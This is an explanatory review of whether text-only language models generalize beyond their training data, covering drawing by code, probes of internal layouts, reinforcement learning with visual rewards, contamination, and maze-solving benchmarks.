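# Cross-modal transfer in text-only models as evidence about generalization beyond the training distribution

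## What text-only models are and what counts as generalizing beyond training

A text-only model is a language model trained on text and code, with no images, sound or sensor data as input. Such models can still do tasks that seem to require sight or a body. GPT-4 drew a recognizable unicorn by writing TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents, and other text-trained models have solved mazes, placed cities on a map and planned the movements of robots. These are examples of cross-modal transfer, in which a system learns something in one modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, images or sound) and uses it on a task in another.

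Every trained system eventually encounters situations that its training did not contain, so people who work on AI safety have reason to care about what carries over in cases like these. If a model can learn the shape of a unicorn without ever receiving a picture of one, perhaps it can also carry values from the conversations that taught them into settings nobody trained it for. Going from shapes to values is a large inference, and it first requires settling whether the unicorn went beyond the training data at all.

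### Learning by predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare word, a digit, a bracket. In training it goes through a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a passage of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

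A token adds about 0.69 to the sum that training minimizes if the model gave it probability 1/2, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1/100. Nothing else enters the objective at this stage, and nobody tells the model what any word refers to. Developers then usually add post-training, in which the model learns from worked examples or from rewards. The first stage uses a very large amount of text. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the launch post *GLM-5* (2026).

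Besides prose, the text used to train a text-only model includes program code, image captions, pictures made of typed characters (ASCII art), tables of latitudes and longitudes, and SVG files, which describe a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates. A model halfway through the SVG file of a bicycle can better predict the numbers that place the second wheel if it has kept track of the first wheel's position and size. Although a text-only model has never received an image, it has been trained on a great many pictures in written form and on a great deal that people wrote while looking at things.

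Even text that describes nothing visible can help with vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained sixteen small language models from scratch, each on a single kind of text, and then connected each one to a vision encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors another model can take as input). The models trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, and those trained on writing about the arts and food, did best on tests of skills such as counting and judging spatial relations. Han and colleagues use the term *visual prior* for knowledge or skill useful for vision that a model acquires from text before it receives any image.

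### A scene, its description and its picture

One simple setup describes all the experiments. Let z be a scene, such as a red square to the left of a blue circle or the street plan of a city. The scene has a text description, t(z), and an appearance as an image, i(z). The learner trains on t(z) for a vast number of scenes. It is then tested on a task defined over i(z), such as producing a picture that a viewer will accept, or over the scene itself, such as saying what lies to the right of the square.

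Han and colleagues similarly describe text and images as different "projections" of one world, an idea they take from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, as models grow larger and train on more varied data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whichever projection they learned from. If so, a capable enough learner could recover the structure of z from t(z) alone.

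Transfer from text is limited by what the text specifies. An SVG file specifies its picture exactly, while a caption specifies very little of its photograph. People write that a kitchen has a window but hardly ever how high the sill is, and more training on descriptions can't supply details that all of them leave out. Transfer should therefore be good for relations that people have to spell out, for instance because code would fail otherwise, and poor for fine visual detail. Han and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In their experiments, the ability to reason about images came mostly from the text, while the ability to perceive what was in them depended more on the vision encoder and on later training with images.

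### New format, new content, new combination

Researchers call a test "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data, but the phrase covers at least three kinds of difference.

A test can be new in *format* even when its content is familiar. For example, a model that has read many times that the Japanese flag is a red disc on a white field might have to draw the flag using drawing commands invented after it was trained.

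A test can be new in *content*. For example, someone describes in ordinary English the floor plan of a museum that opened after the training data was collected, then asks for the shortest way from the entrance to the café. The model was trained on plenty of sentences like these, but none about this building.

The *combination* can also be new. Opossums and electric scooters both appear fairly often in text, but an opossum riding an electric scooter does not.

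Switching from text to images drastically changes the format of the input but may not change its content. A photograph of a kitchen, as an array of pixel values, has no surface resemblance to a paragraph about a kitchen, but the training text is full of kitchens. In terms of the model above, i replaces t while z stays among the familiar scenes. Passing such a test shows that what a model learned survives a change of encoding. It does not show how the model would handle scenes unlike any in its training text.

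In many of the drawing experiments, even the change of format is smaller than it looks. A text-only model that writes an SVG file reads and writes only text, in a notation that was in its training data, and only the judge deals with an image.

### Retrieval, structure or procedure

Suppose a text-only model correctly gives the distance between two towns. There are three rival explanations.

- *Retrieval*: the answer was in the text. Somebody had written the distance down, and the model reproduces it.
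- *Structure*: the model learned the structure behind the text. From countless remarks about roads, borders and journeys it built up something like a map, and it reads the distance off that.
- *Procedure*: a general method worked on symbols. The model has both towns' coordinates, applies the formula for distance, and would do the same for any pairs of numbers.

Different tests can distinguish these possibilities. If the model relies on retrieval, it should do well on pairs of towns whose distance people often state and badly on pairs whose distance no one has stated. If it has a map, it should do well on both kinds of pairs, and its errors should be consistent. For example, if it places a town too far north, all its distances to that town should be wrong. If it relies on a procedure, it should do as well on invented towns as on real ones when the prompt supplies the coordinates, and do badly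 when the prompt doesn't.

Mixtures of recall and computation are hard to classify. A model might recall two sets of coordinates from a table and then apply the formula, and its answers can look just like those of a model with an internal map. A probe, which is a small predictor trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain, helps distinguish the two. It helps more to change something and see whether the model's behavior changes too.

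A model may be retrieving an answer if its training data contained the test item or material close enough to give the answer, a problem called contamination. Training data can run to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to check by reading. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives a small example of how hard contamination is to judge from the outside. Willison, a software developer, has for years publicly asked new models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, produced an excellent one, with wheels and pedals that turned, but when asked for an opossum on an e-scooter, it drew a hardly recognizable animal. Contamination with the famous pelican prompt would produce this pattern. However, the previous version, GLM-5.1, had drawn an excellent opossum, and one drawing per prompt is very little evidence.

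In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between explanations for how text-only models can draw. They invented six drawing commands for a 24-by-24-cell canvas, so that no training data could contain pictures in that notation. They tested eight open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) that take only text and code.

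In the translation task the prompt states every shape's position, size and color, and never names what the shapes might depict. The model has only to put the geometry into code. Nedungadi and colleagues scored the result by overlap. For each part i of the reference picture they took the area Rᵢ that the part should cover and the area Gᵢ that the model's matching shapes did cover, and averaged over the n parts:

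PIoU = (1/n) Σᵢ |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|.

All eight models carried out the procedure well. Each model's median score was 1, which is a perfect drawing, and 98.1% of 13,920 attempts cleared the pass mark of 0.6.

In the layout task, the prompt names an object or a simple scene but leaves the arrangement open, so the geometry has to come from the model. Two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, graded the pictures from 0 to 5. This time the eight models' scores diverged, with one judge's averages ranging from 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B to 3.57 for GLM-4 32B. The other judge scored about a point higher but ranked the models in the same order. All eight models could turn stated geometry into code, so that skill cannot explain the differences.

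The remaining explanations are retrieval and structure. When Nedungadi and colleagues let the models answer the same prompts in SVG, and redrew the results at the same coarse resolution, all eight models scored higher, by 0.37 points on average. They suspect that the training data included similar SVG pictures. This is plausible, but composing in a well-practiced notation may simply be easier, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two possibilities. The invented commands do not completely rule out retrieval either. A model could recall the SVG code for a house and convert it to the new commands, and the translation task showed that these models are good at converting.

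Nedungadi and colleagues used probes to predict, from a model's activations before it had written any code, which parts of the canvas it would fill. For all eight models, these predictions were better than ones made from the words of the prompt alone. For two of the models, they then split the target into the layout that the other seven models tended to draw for that prompt and whatever was peculiar to the model itself. The activations accounted for 55% and 57% of the variation in the shared layout, and for essentially none of the rest. So the activations contain a rough plan of the generic layout. This is some evidence for structure, but all eight models presumably learned from much the same web. They may share a layout because houses do stand on hills, or because the same few drawings of houses are in every training set.

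To study how a model produces a particular drawing, experimenters stopped it after its first drawing command and added the model's own next command, in some runs changing the coordinates so that the shape landed in the wrong place. GLM-4 32B went on to draw more in 43.8% of runs when the shape was in the right place and in 84.6% when it was displaced. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 2.5% and 41.2%. The models evidently kept track of what was already on the canvas through the numbers in the code. Because the experimenters changed the code and not the activations, the results do not show that the plan found by the probe affects the drawing.

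### Concepts, skills and goals

Concepts, skills and goals can all transfer. A *concept* is a representation of what something is, such as the color red, the relation "to the left of", or a bicycle. A *skill* is a reliable way of getting a result, such as writing correct drawing code or carrying a deduction through ten steps. A *goal* is what a system's behavior reliably steers toward across situations, as distinct from what the system knows or can do.

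Concepts, skills and goals each need a different kind of evidence. A probe or a well-chosen question can reveal a concept, and a score on a task can reveal a skill. Identifying a goal requires observing what the system does when it is free to choose between actions, in situations where the intended goal and a rival goal would lead to different ones. For example, a model that has the concept of a dangerous instruction and the skill to spot one in a photograph might refuse to follow it, follow it, or use the skill to find more. Knowing that the model has the concept and the skill isn't enough to predict which it will do. The drawing experiments, by design, provide no evidence about goals, because the prompt specifies the model's aim. The distinction matters in practice because a system can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for a goal its designers did not intend, a failure called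 goal misgeneralization.

### Which text-only models remain

Few strong current models are suitable for such tests, because the leading proprietary models accept images and the main open-weight families began to do so during 2026. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was a pure text model and that K2.5 added vision. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* (2026) described the lack of image support in DeepSeek V4 as a real omission, and DeepSeek added it within five months. The dates below come mostly from SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a running list of new open models kept by a project that makes software for running them.

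| Family | Late text-only release | First release with image input in the main line |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2 | K2.5, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |

A few text-only models remain. SGLang tags Ant Ling's Ling-3.1-flash, from October 2026, as a language model but not as "multimodal", though such tags are only a rough guide to what a model accepts. The strongest text-only model is probably Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. TrustList's directory entry *Ergo* lists text as the model's only input and output. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon (2026) reported 74.2% for Ergo, 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accepts images, and 71.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon's demonstrations include a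 rendering of starlight bending around a black hole, which Ergo programmed from a single prompt.

A model that takes only text as input can no longer be assumed to have learned only from text. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, some of which have seen images. A person captioning a photograph writes a line or two, but a vision-language model can write a page on where every object stands, and can do this for a billion photographs. Information from images can also reach a text-only model through post-training, if a developer has a vision-language model grade the web pages it builds and uses the grades as rewards. The text-only model GLM-5.2 ranked second on a leaderboard for building web pages, which surprised Willison, who had assumed that a model needed image input to do that well. Text alone may have been enough, but downloading the weights does not settle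 the question, and developers seldom publish enough about their training data to rule out the other routes.

The models with cleaner training data are older or smaller. The eight models in Nedungadi and colleagues' experiment, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, date from 2023 to 2025, when models had written a smaller share of the available text. Han and colleagues trained their own models, which let them control what text each one was trained on. But their standard model was trained on only 30 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what GLM-5 received.

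## Drawing pictures by writing code

### The unicorn and the model that drew it

The best-known picture by a language model is the GPT-4 unicorn. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ and got code for a crude but recognizable animal. The model also restored the horn after they deleted the lines that drew it and asked for it back. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they took this as evidence that a pure language model can, in some sense, see.

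Bubeck and colleagues described the version they tested as "text-only for inputs", meaning that users could send it only text. OpenAI may still have trained it on images, since a developer can turn off a network's image input without changing the parameters it learned from images.

OpenAI has published little about whether GPT-4's training included images. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts images and text, and lists separate exam results for a version with "no vision", but OpenAI withheld the details of the dataset and training method. Six months later, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) stated that GPT-4 and its version with image input went through the same training process, which began with next-word prediction on "a large dataset of text and image data". The unicorn therefore more likely came from a network whose training included images, though Bubeck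 and colleagues may have had an earlier version trained only on text.

It is also unclear how much TikZ code the model had learned from, but there is a lot of it online. *AutomaTikZ* (2023) describes a collection of captioned TikZ drawings from research papers and a question-and-answer site for TeX users. *TikZilla* (2026) extracted over 400,000 distinct TikZ samples from about 5,500 GitHub repositories. Most of these are presumably scientific diagrams, so GPT-4's training data may not have included a TikZ unicorn, but it quite possibly included a horse or two. The evidence is less clear for later models, because *AutomaTikZ* enlarged its collection with TikZ drawings of further objects by GPT-4 itself, and a later model trained on such a collection learns from those drawings.

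Eşref Armağan, a Turkish painter born blind, is a human precedent, of sorts, for drawing without sight. He draws scenes in linear perspective, with consistent shading and near objects covering far ones. Researchers who scanned his brain found his visual cortex active while he drew. Nedungadi and colleagues cite him to show that a person can have a usable model of visual layout without having seen anything. But Armağan can explore scenes directly, by running his hands around a cup or walking across a room, while a text-only model has only descriptions of them.

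### A vision check-up

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) extended the test from one animal to thousands of prompts. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 (one of which they call Davinci) and GPT-4 without image input, so the doubt about GPT-4's training applies here too. Each model drew 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes described in captions of real photographs. The models wrote their code in four drawing languages, including TikZ.

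Sharma and colleagues scored each drawing with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP ranked all the descriptions in the same category by how well they fitted the drawing, and the score was the correct description's percentile rank, so first place scored 100% and a random picture averaged 50%. These ranks agreed well with human judgments (r = 0.82). Scores fell as the subjects became more complex, from shapes to scenes. The drawings often had the right objects in roughly the right places but lacked texture and exact outlines, and objects that should have touched often didn't. All the models drew digits badly; digits are common in text, but people rarely describe their shapes.

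One of the better drawings shows a car-shaped cake. The prompt was the caption of a photograph of a birthday party, and people often bake such cakes and write about them. In its news article *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, nevertheless presents the cake as a combination of two random concepts.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, from code to concept. Volunteers had two minutes to draw an object or scene in a simple paint program, which recorded their strokes as code. This code was not in the training data and had no comments or variable names to reveal the subject. The models then had to pick the right description out of five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 162 drawings of objects, Davinci got 13.6%, GPT-3.5 22.8% and GPT-4 23.4%. On 113 drawings of scenes, Davinci got 22.1%, GPT-4 21.2%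 and GPT-3.5 38.0%, the only one of the six scores that is clearly better than guessing.

A person who can draw a bicycle can also recognize one, but these models could draw objects that they failed to recognize in other drawings. The drawings they failed to recognize tended to show their subject in an unusual way. This would be expected if a model had learned a few stock arrangements of shapes for each object but had little general grasp of how shapes make up that object. However, the recognition test is also harder for a reason unrelated to concepts, since the model has to interpret a long list of someone's wobbly strokes, whereas it can choose tidy circles and rectangles when it draws.

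In a third test, the researchers repeatedly told a model that its code did not accurately represent the concept and asked how it could do better, without showing it an image or giving specific criticism. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. Generating 20 separate drawings and keeping the best one helped less, so the improvement did not come only from having more attempts. A single drawing therefore understates what a model can produce from what it learned in training.

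Finally, Sharma and colleagues used the drawings to train a vision system. They blended about 80,000 of them, six at a time, into 1.3 million images and trained a standard vision network on these without labels. They tested the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In one test, they froze the network and trained a single layer on top of it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In the other, which used 100 categories, they gave each photograph the category of the photographs whose representations in the network were most similar to its own.

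| Training images | Accuracy, 1,000 categories | Accuracy, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 4.36% | 4.28% |
| Random overlapping shapes ("dead leaves") | 20.00% | 12.76% |
| Fractals | 23.86% | 17.24% |
| Drawings by the GPT-3.5 versions only | 33.60% | 22.42% |
| All the drawings | 36.16% | 27.44% |
| StyleGAN as a pattern generator | 38.12% | 33.00% |
| Shaders (thousands of small image programs) | 44.83% | 43.24% |
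| All the drawings mixed with shaders | 46.03% | 43.36% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.59% | 57.04% |

The row without GPT-4 is the most useful because its results don't depend on how GPT-4 was trained. Its scores are a little lower than those for all the drawings, but it also uses only about 31,000 drawings.

Still, the experiment is weaker evidence of visual knowledge than it first appears. Training on fractals, which depict no objects, improved the network's score more than half as much as training on all the drawings. The shaders, which are mostly rich abstract textures, did much better than the drawings. The score seems to depend on variety and texture at least as much as on knowledge of what objects look like. MIT CSAIL reported that the system outperformed other procedurally generated image sets, but the drawings on their own beat only the simpler ones.

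### Stated geometry and unstated layout

A bad picture could come from bad code or from a poor idea of where things go. AM-Bench, a benchmark by Nedungadi and colleagues, separates these causes with a translation task, where the prompt states the geometry, and a layout task, where it does not.

A small example shows how the overlap score for translation works. Suppose that the prompt asks for a red square of 6 by 6 cells and, below it, a blue bar 4 cells high and 10 cells wide. A model gets the square right and draws the bar two columns too far to the right. The two squares coincide on all 36 cells. The requested bar and the drawn bar share 4 × 8 = 32 cells and together cover 40 + 40 − 32 = 48. With R for the requested parts and G for the drawn ones,

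PIoU = ½ (|R₁ ∩ G₁| / |R₁ ∪ G₁| + |R₂ ∩ G₂| / |R₂ ∪ G₂|) = ½ (36/36 + 32/48) ≈ 0.83.

This passes, since the pass mark is 0.6. A bar five columns off would also pass, with ½ (1 + 20/60) ≈ 0.67, so the mark is fairly lenient. This hardly affects the result, because every model's median score was 1. Random placements of the right shapes scored 0.072 on average.

A better objection is that the reference pictures were easy, since all 145 came from drawings that two of the Qwen models had already produced. Nedungadi and colleagues therefore built 100 harder ones, with up to 16 parts, some of them tiny or very elongated. The same two models averaged 1.000 and 0.998 on these. They did make mistakes on 5 of 13 hand-drawn icons, including scissors and a bicycle. These five needed unfilled outlines, which the drawing tool could produce but the instructions never mentioned. The models drew solid discs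 rather than guess at commands they hadn't been told about.

The layout task has 150 prompts in three groups: simple shapes and patterns, recognizable things such as flags and cats, and arrangements of several elements. Nedungadi and colleagues expected the arrangements to be hardest, but the first judge gave recognizable things the lowest average, 2.45 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for arrangements and 3.23 for shapes. They blame the coarse canvas, since a cat needs finer detail than 24 by 24 cells allow. The result also fits the idea that text conveys relations better than outlines. The phrase "a smaller white hexagon inside a large teal one" specifies almost the whole picture, which no sentence can do for the outline of a cat.

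These scores depend on AI judges, which is a weakness but probably doesn't invalidate them. Two people compared 350 pairs of drawings and agreed on 70.6% of them. When both preferred the same drawing and the first AI judge also had a preference, the judge's choice matched theirs in 61 of 74 cases.

### What SVG, probes and misplaced shapes add

Models gained an average of 0.37 from answering the layout prompts in SVG, but the gains varied widely. CodeLlama 34B, the weakest model on the invented canvas, gained 0.76. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the second strongest, gained 0.09, which could be noise. If the gains come from exposure to similar SVG files, as Nedungadi and colleagues suspect, perhaps the stronger models can apply what they learned to an unfamiliar notation, while the weaker ones need the familiar one. But exposure may explain only part of the average gain, because SVG also allowed ellipses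 and curved paths, which the canvas commands lacked, and the SVG prompt included advice on how to draw repeating patterns.

The probes predicted a coarse version of each picture. Nedungadi and colleagues divided the canvas into a 6-by-6 grid and recorded how often a model's repeated attempts at a prompt drew into each square. For GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the two models they examined most closely, the words of the prompt alone accounted for 29% of the variation in the layout that the other models shared, about half as much as the activations did. (Earlier researchers had used similar probes to recover an Othello board from a model trained on lists of moves.)

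The probes did not pick up what was peculiar to each of these two models, even though those peculiarities were consistent enough that half of a model's attempts predicted the other half well. Across all eight models, a probe on one model's activations predicted the other models' layouts about as well as that model's own. Before writing any code, then, a model seems to have only the stock layout for its prompt, and the details specific to that model arise as it writes. However, these probes could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated probe might have found more.

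In the experiment with misplaced shapes, the clearest results came from drawings that were already complete. Shifting the last shape by about nine cells raised the rate of resumed drawing by roughly 40 percentage points for both models. A shift of about four cells raised it by only 8 points for GLM-4 32B and 16 for Gemma 2 27B. The response therefore depended on how far the shape had moved, but it is less clear that the models were fixing the mistake, because only Gemma 2 27B drew in the vacated spot more often than chance would explain.

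### Training with visual rewards

In 2025 two groups used reinforcement learning to train text-only models to draw, with rewards based on the rendered picture. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) first measured how well existing models wrote SVG for prompts that required particular colors, positions and counts, such as three apples and four bananas. A judge model graded the results out of 100. The text-only models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B averaged 57.4 and 45.2. GPT-4o, which accepts images, averaged 48.3, so image input was not decisive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored highest, at 84.8. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small text-only model, scored 8.8.

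They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. For each caption the model wrote a group of SVG files, a program rendered them, and a vision network compared each picture with the caption. If t is the network's vector for the caption and v its vector for the picture, the reward was

r = ½ (cos(t, v) + 1),

or zero if the file did not render. Training made the files that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model a correct SVG file. Its score went from 8.8 to 60.8, which is above DeepSeek-R1.

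The trained model drew with much the same basic shapes as before but broke objects into more parts. It built a motorcycle from four parts early in training and from eight later. To test whether the reward merely brought out an ability the model already had, Chen and colleagues let an early version draw many times and kept its best attempt. They extrapolated that the early version would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per prompt to match later versions. If that is right, the early version hardly had the ability in practice.

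Part of the model's gain was visual information that had never been in its text. Chen and colleagues describe the method as distilling knowledge from vision networks. When CLIP supplied the reward, the model came to use mostly plain red and blue; when another vision network, SigLIP, supplied it, the model used muted grays and greens. The model still accepted only text, but its palette came from a network trained on images. The 60.8 is therefore weak evidence of what text alone can teach, although the 8.8 and DeepSeek-R1's 57.4 still count as evidence.

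In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Qwen3-8B, another text-only model, using 16,000 captions and no SVG examples. The trained model drew pictures that closely followed the prompts, but it still had trouble with precise curves and fell back on basic shapes. The researchers also trained a vision-language model to copy images as SVG. Its error started at 23.1 and fell to 14.2 after training with rewards alone, 8.6 after training on SVG examples alone and 4.4 after both. Training with rewards led to a much lower error when the model had already learned from many SVG examples, which is another sign of how much exposure to SVG matters.

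### Drawings that nobody has published

Contamination is much less of a worry when hardly anyone would have drawn the picture. *PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) gave models a list of connections, such as A–B, A–C and B–C, and asked for a diagram in typed characters with no lines crossing. It used 199 networks of two to seven points, all of which can be drawn without crossings. Collections that pair such diagrams with their lists of connections are practically nonexistent online. Even a model that had memorized a diagram would have to match its labels to those in the prompt, for instance A, B and C to X, Y and Z.

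GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest of the 91 model configurations, with 159.5 out of 199, but it accepts images. The best text-only model, GLM-4.7, scored 84.0, slightly more than the 83.5 of Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepts images. All the models date from December 2025 or earlier, and scores had been rising steadily with each generation, so current models probably do better.

Scores depended much more on the number of lines than on the number of points. Nikitin and Kravchenko point out that scores would fall with more lines even if a model drew each line correctly with the same probability p, regardless of the others, because it would get all m lines right with probability pᵐ. But the averages fell faster than that. Networks with 5 lines scored 46.4%, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.86. The same p predicts about 25% for 9 lines and 18% for 11, while the actual averages were 8.3% and 1.6%. So the lines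 seem to interfere with one another, as they would if the difficulty lay in finding a layout that works as a whole. This is partly due to the medium, since typed characters allow only horizontal, vertical and diagonal strokes, and some networks that are easy to draw on paper barely fit.

Reasoning in words before drawing helped a great deal here. Kimi K2, a text-only model, scored 25.0, and its reasoning version scored 78.0. But in the SVG experiments of Chen and colleagues, a model trained to reason before drawing did about as well as one trained to draw directly. A likely explanation is that a motorcycle has a standard layout that a model can just write down, but the model has to work out the layout of an arbitrary network step by step. If so, the diagrams are stronger evidence that the model uses a general procedure than that it has anything like a mental picture.

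### Allowing for contamination

If every text-only model's training data included a labeled drawing in code of every common object, that would explain the unicorn, the stock layouts, the advantage of SVG, and the failure to recognize drawings that show familiar things in unusual ways. It would not explain the planar networks, or why a model starts drawing again when a shape is in the wrong place. It would only partly explain the pictures drawn with invented commands, because a model that has memorized a house in SVG still has to convert it into the invented commands.

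The remaining evidence shows a real but limited kind of generalization. The models can work in a format that did not exist when they were trained, and they can satisfy a combination of constraints that nobody had put together before. But even the strictest tests used familiar content, such as circles, houses, and points joined by lines. No experiment tested whether a model could draw a kind of thing that its training text had never described, and it is hard to see how a model could do so.

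We also don't know whether the stock layouts came from prose or from other people's drawing code. One test would be to train a model on text with all drawing code removed, teach it a few invented drawing commands, and ask it to draw a bicycle. If it placed the wheels side by side under the frame, the arrangement would have come from prose. Han and colleagues trained models from scratch on selected kinds of text, so the method exists, but their models were small. That could be a serious obstacle, because even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not reliably write drawing code that ran when Sharma and colleagues tried it.

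## Solving mazes described in text

A route through a maze either reaches the exit or runs into a wall, so scoring it requires no judgment about quality. A program can also generate a new random maze for every test, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination. A model that reliably solves new mazes must be working out the routes. It may use something like an internal map or a procedure that operates on symbols, and which one it needs depends partly on how the experimenter writes the maze.

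### One maze in two encodings

Here is a small maze as a character grid. S marks the start, E the exit, # a wall and a dot an open cell. The allowed moves are up, down, left and right.

```
S.#.
#...
..#.
.#E.
```

The same maze can be written as an adjacency list, which contains every pair of open cells that touch. Each cell has a row number and a column number, starting from zero at the top left, and the pairs are in no particular order.

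```
(2,3)-(3,3)  (0,0)-(0,1)  (2,0)-(3,0)  (1,1)-(1,2)
(0,3)-(1,3)  (3,2)-(3,3)  (0,1)-(1,1)  (1,1)-(2,1)
(1,2)-(1,3)  (2,0)-(2,1)  (1,3)-(2,3)
start (0,0)  exit (3,2)
```

To solve the maze from the list, a solver begins with the only pair that contains the start, which leads to (0,1) and then to (1,1). Here the route splits. One branch goes through (2,1) and (2,0) to (3,0), which appears in no other pair, so that branch is a dead end. The other goes through (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) to the exit at (3,2). The route is right, down, right, right, down, down, left.

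None of this required knowing where any cell is. If the cells were twelve people and the pairs were friendships, the same steps would find a chain of friends from the first person to the last. Using the list requires matching entries exactly and keeping track of which branches have been exhausted.

A person can solve the grid at a glance, but a language model receives it as a single sequence of characters, one row after another. The cell to the right is the next character, while the cell below comes five characters later (four for the row and one for the line break). The model therefore has to keep track of columns to tell which vertical moves are possible, whereas the list gives those moves directly. The grid also makes it obvious that (2,1) is diagonally next to the exit, but this doesn't help because that branch is a dead end.

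### Exploring without seeing the whole map

An early test of this kind appeared in the 2023 report by Bubeck and colleagues that made the GPT-4 unicorn famous. GPT-4 explored part of an imaginary house by giving directions in text and being told where it ended up. It then wrote plotting code that accurately drew the part it had explored as a diagram of boxes and lines. The test covered only one house and was not scored, and the conversation already contained every connection between rooms that the diagram needed.

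*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tests how well models explore mazes described in text. At each step, the model received its own coordinates, the exit's coordinates, and the number of open cells in each direction before a wall. It also received a list of every position it had visited, with the distances it had been given there, and replied with a move. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 15×15, with five per size. A run failed if the model visited one cell ten times or made more than 3n² moves in an n×n maze. According to Einarsson, nobody had published a dataset in this format. All eight models accept images, so the test measures navigation through text rather than what a model can learn from text alone.

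OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15 and the one 30×30 maze that Einarsson tried, but failed at 40×40. The largest maze that Claude Sonnet 4 solved was 12×12. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 11×11, GPT-4o reached 8×8, and GPT-4o-mini solved none.

Every failure came from returning repeatedly to the same cells, although the prompt listed the cells that the model had already visited. The rule of keeping the right hand on the wall would have prevented this. Each maze had a single solution and, as usual with the method that generated them, no loops, so following the rule means passing through each connection between cells at most twice. In an n × n maze, that takes at most 2(n² − 1) moves and visits no cell more than four times, which is well within Einarsson's limits. A model could therefore succeed without a map, and the models that failed did not follow even this rule consistently.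 The routes that o3 took were close to the shortest possible, which the rule would rarely achieve.

Einarsson ran the same mazes with instructions and directions in Icelandic. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 12×12 to 8×8, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 11×11 to 8×8. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 8×8 in both languages, and o3 again solved everything. With so few mazes, only the difference across all models combined was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Einarsson concludes that spatial reasoning in these models comes from patterns in language. An internal map should not depend on the word for "north", so the result is evidence against a language-independent map in the weaker models. However, a model that reasons worse in Icelandic generally would show the same drop.

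### The gap between lists and grids

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared the two encodings directly. They generated 50 mazes for each size from 5×5 to 9×9 and gave each one to four models as an adjacency list and as a character grid. In some runs the prompt simply asked for the path. In others it asked for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. These are the accuracies on 5×5 mazes, without worked examples in the prompt:

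| Model | List, path only | List, chain of thought | Grid, path only | Grid, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 86% to 34% when only the encoding changed, and from 42% to 14% on 9×9 mazes. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved no 5×5 mazes when the prompt asked only for the path, but it solved 78% of those given as lists when it used a chain of thought. It also solved 74% of the lists when the prompt asked for the path first and an explanation afterwards, so it did not need to reason in writing before answering, unless it ignored the requested order. Yet it solved 28% of the 6×6 lists with the path-only prompt, so something besides difficulty, perhaps the form of its answers, may have affected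 its scores. GPT-5-mini showed no gap between the encodings, but mainly because it did badly on the lists.

Unlike Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-Chat does not accept images, but its gap was similar to those of Gemini and Claude. Whatever the other models learned from images did not make a grid of characters easy for them to read.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods and lack a robust spatial model. A model that turned both encodings into the same internal map should find a route equally well from either. But the scoring weakens this conclusion. The mazes contained loops and often had several valid routes, yet an answer counted only if it exactly matched the reference path. The four models' best 5×5 grid scores across all prompts were also suspiciously similar, at 34%, 34%, 36% and 38%, although their best list scores ranged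 from 42% to 86%. This suggests that the scoring limited the grid results by rejecting many correct answers in that format.

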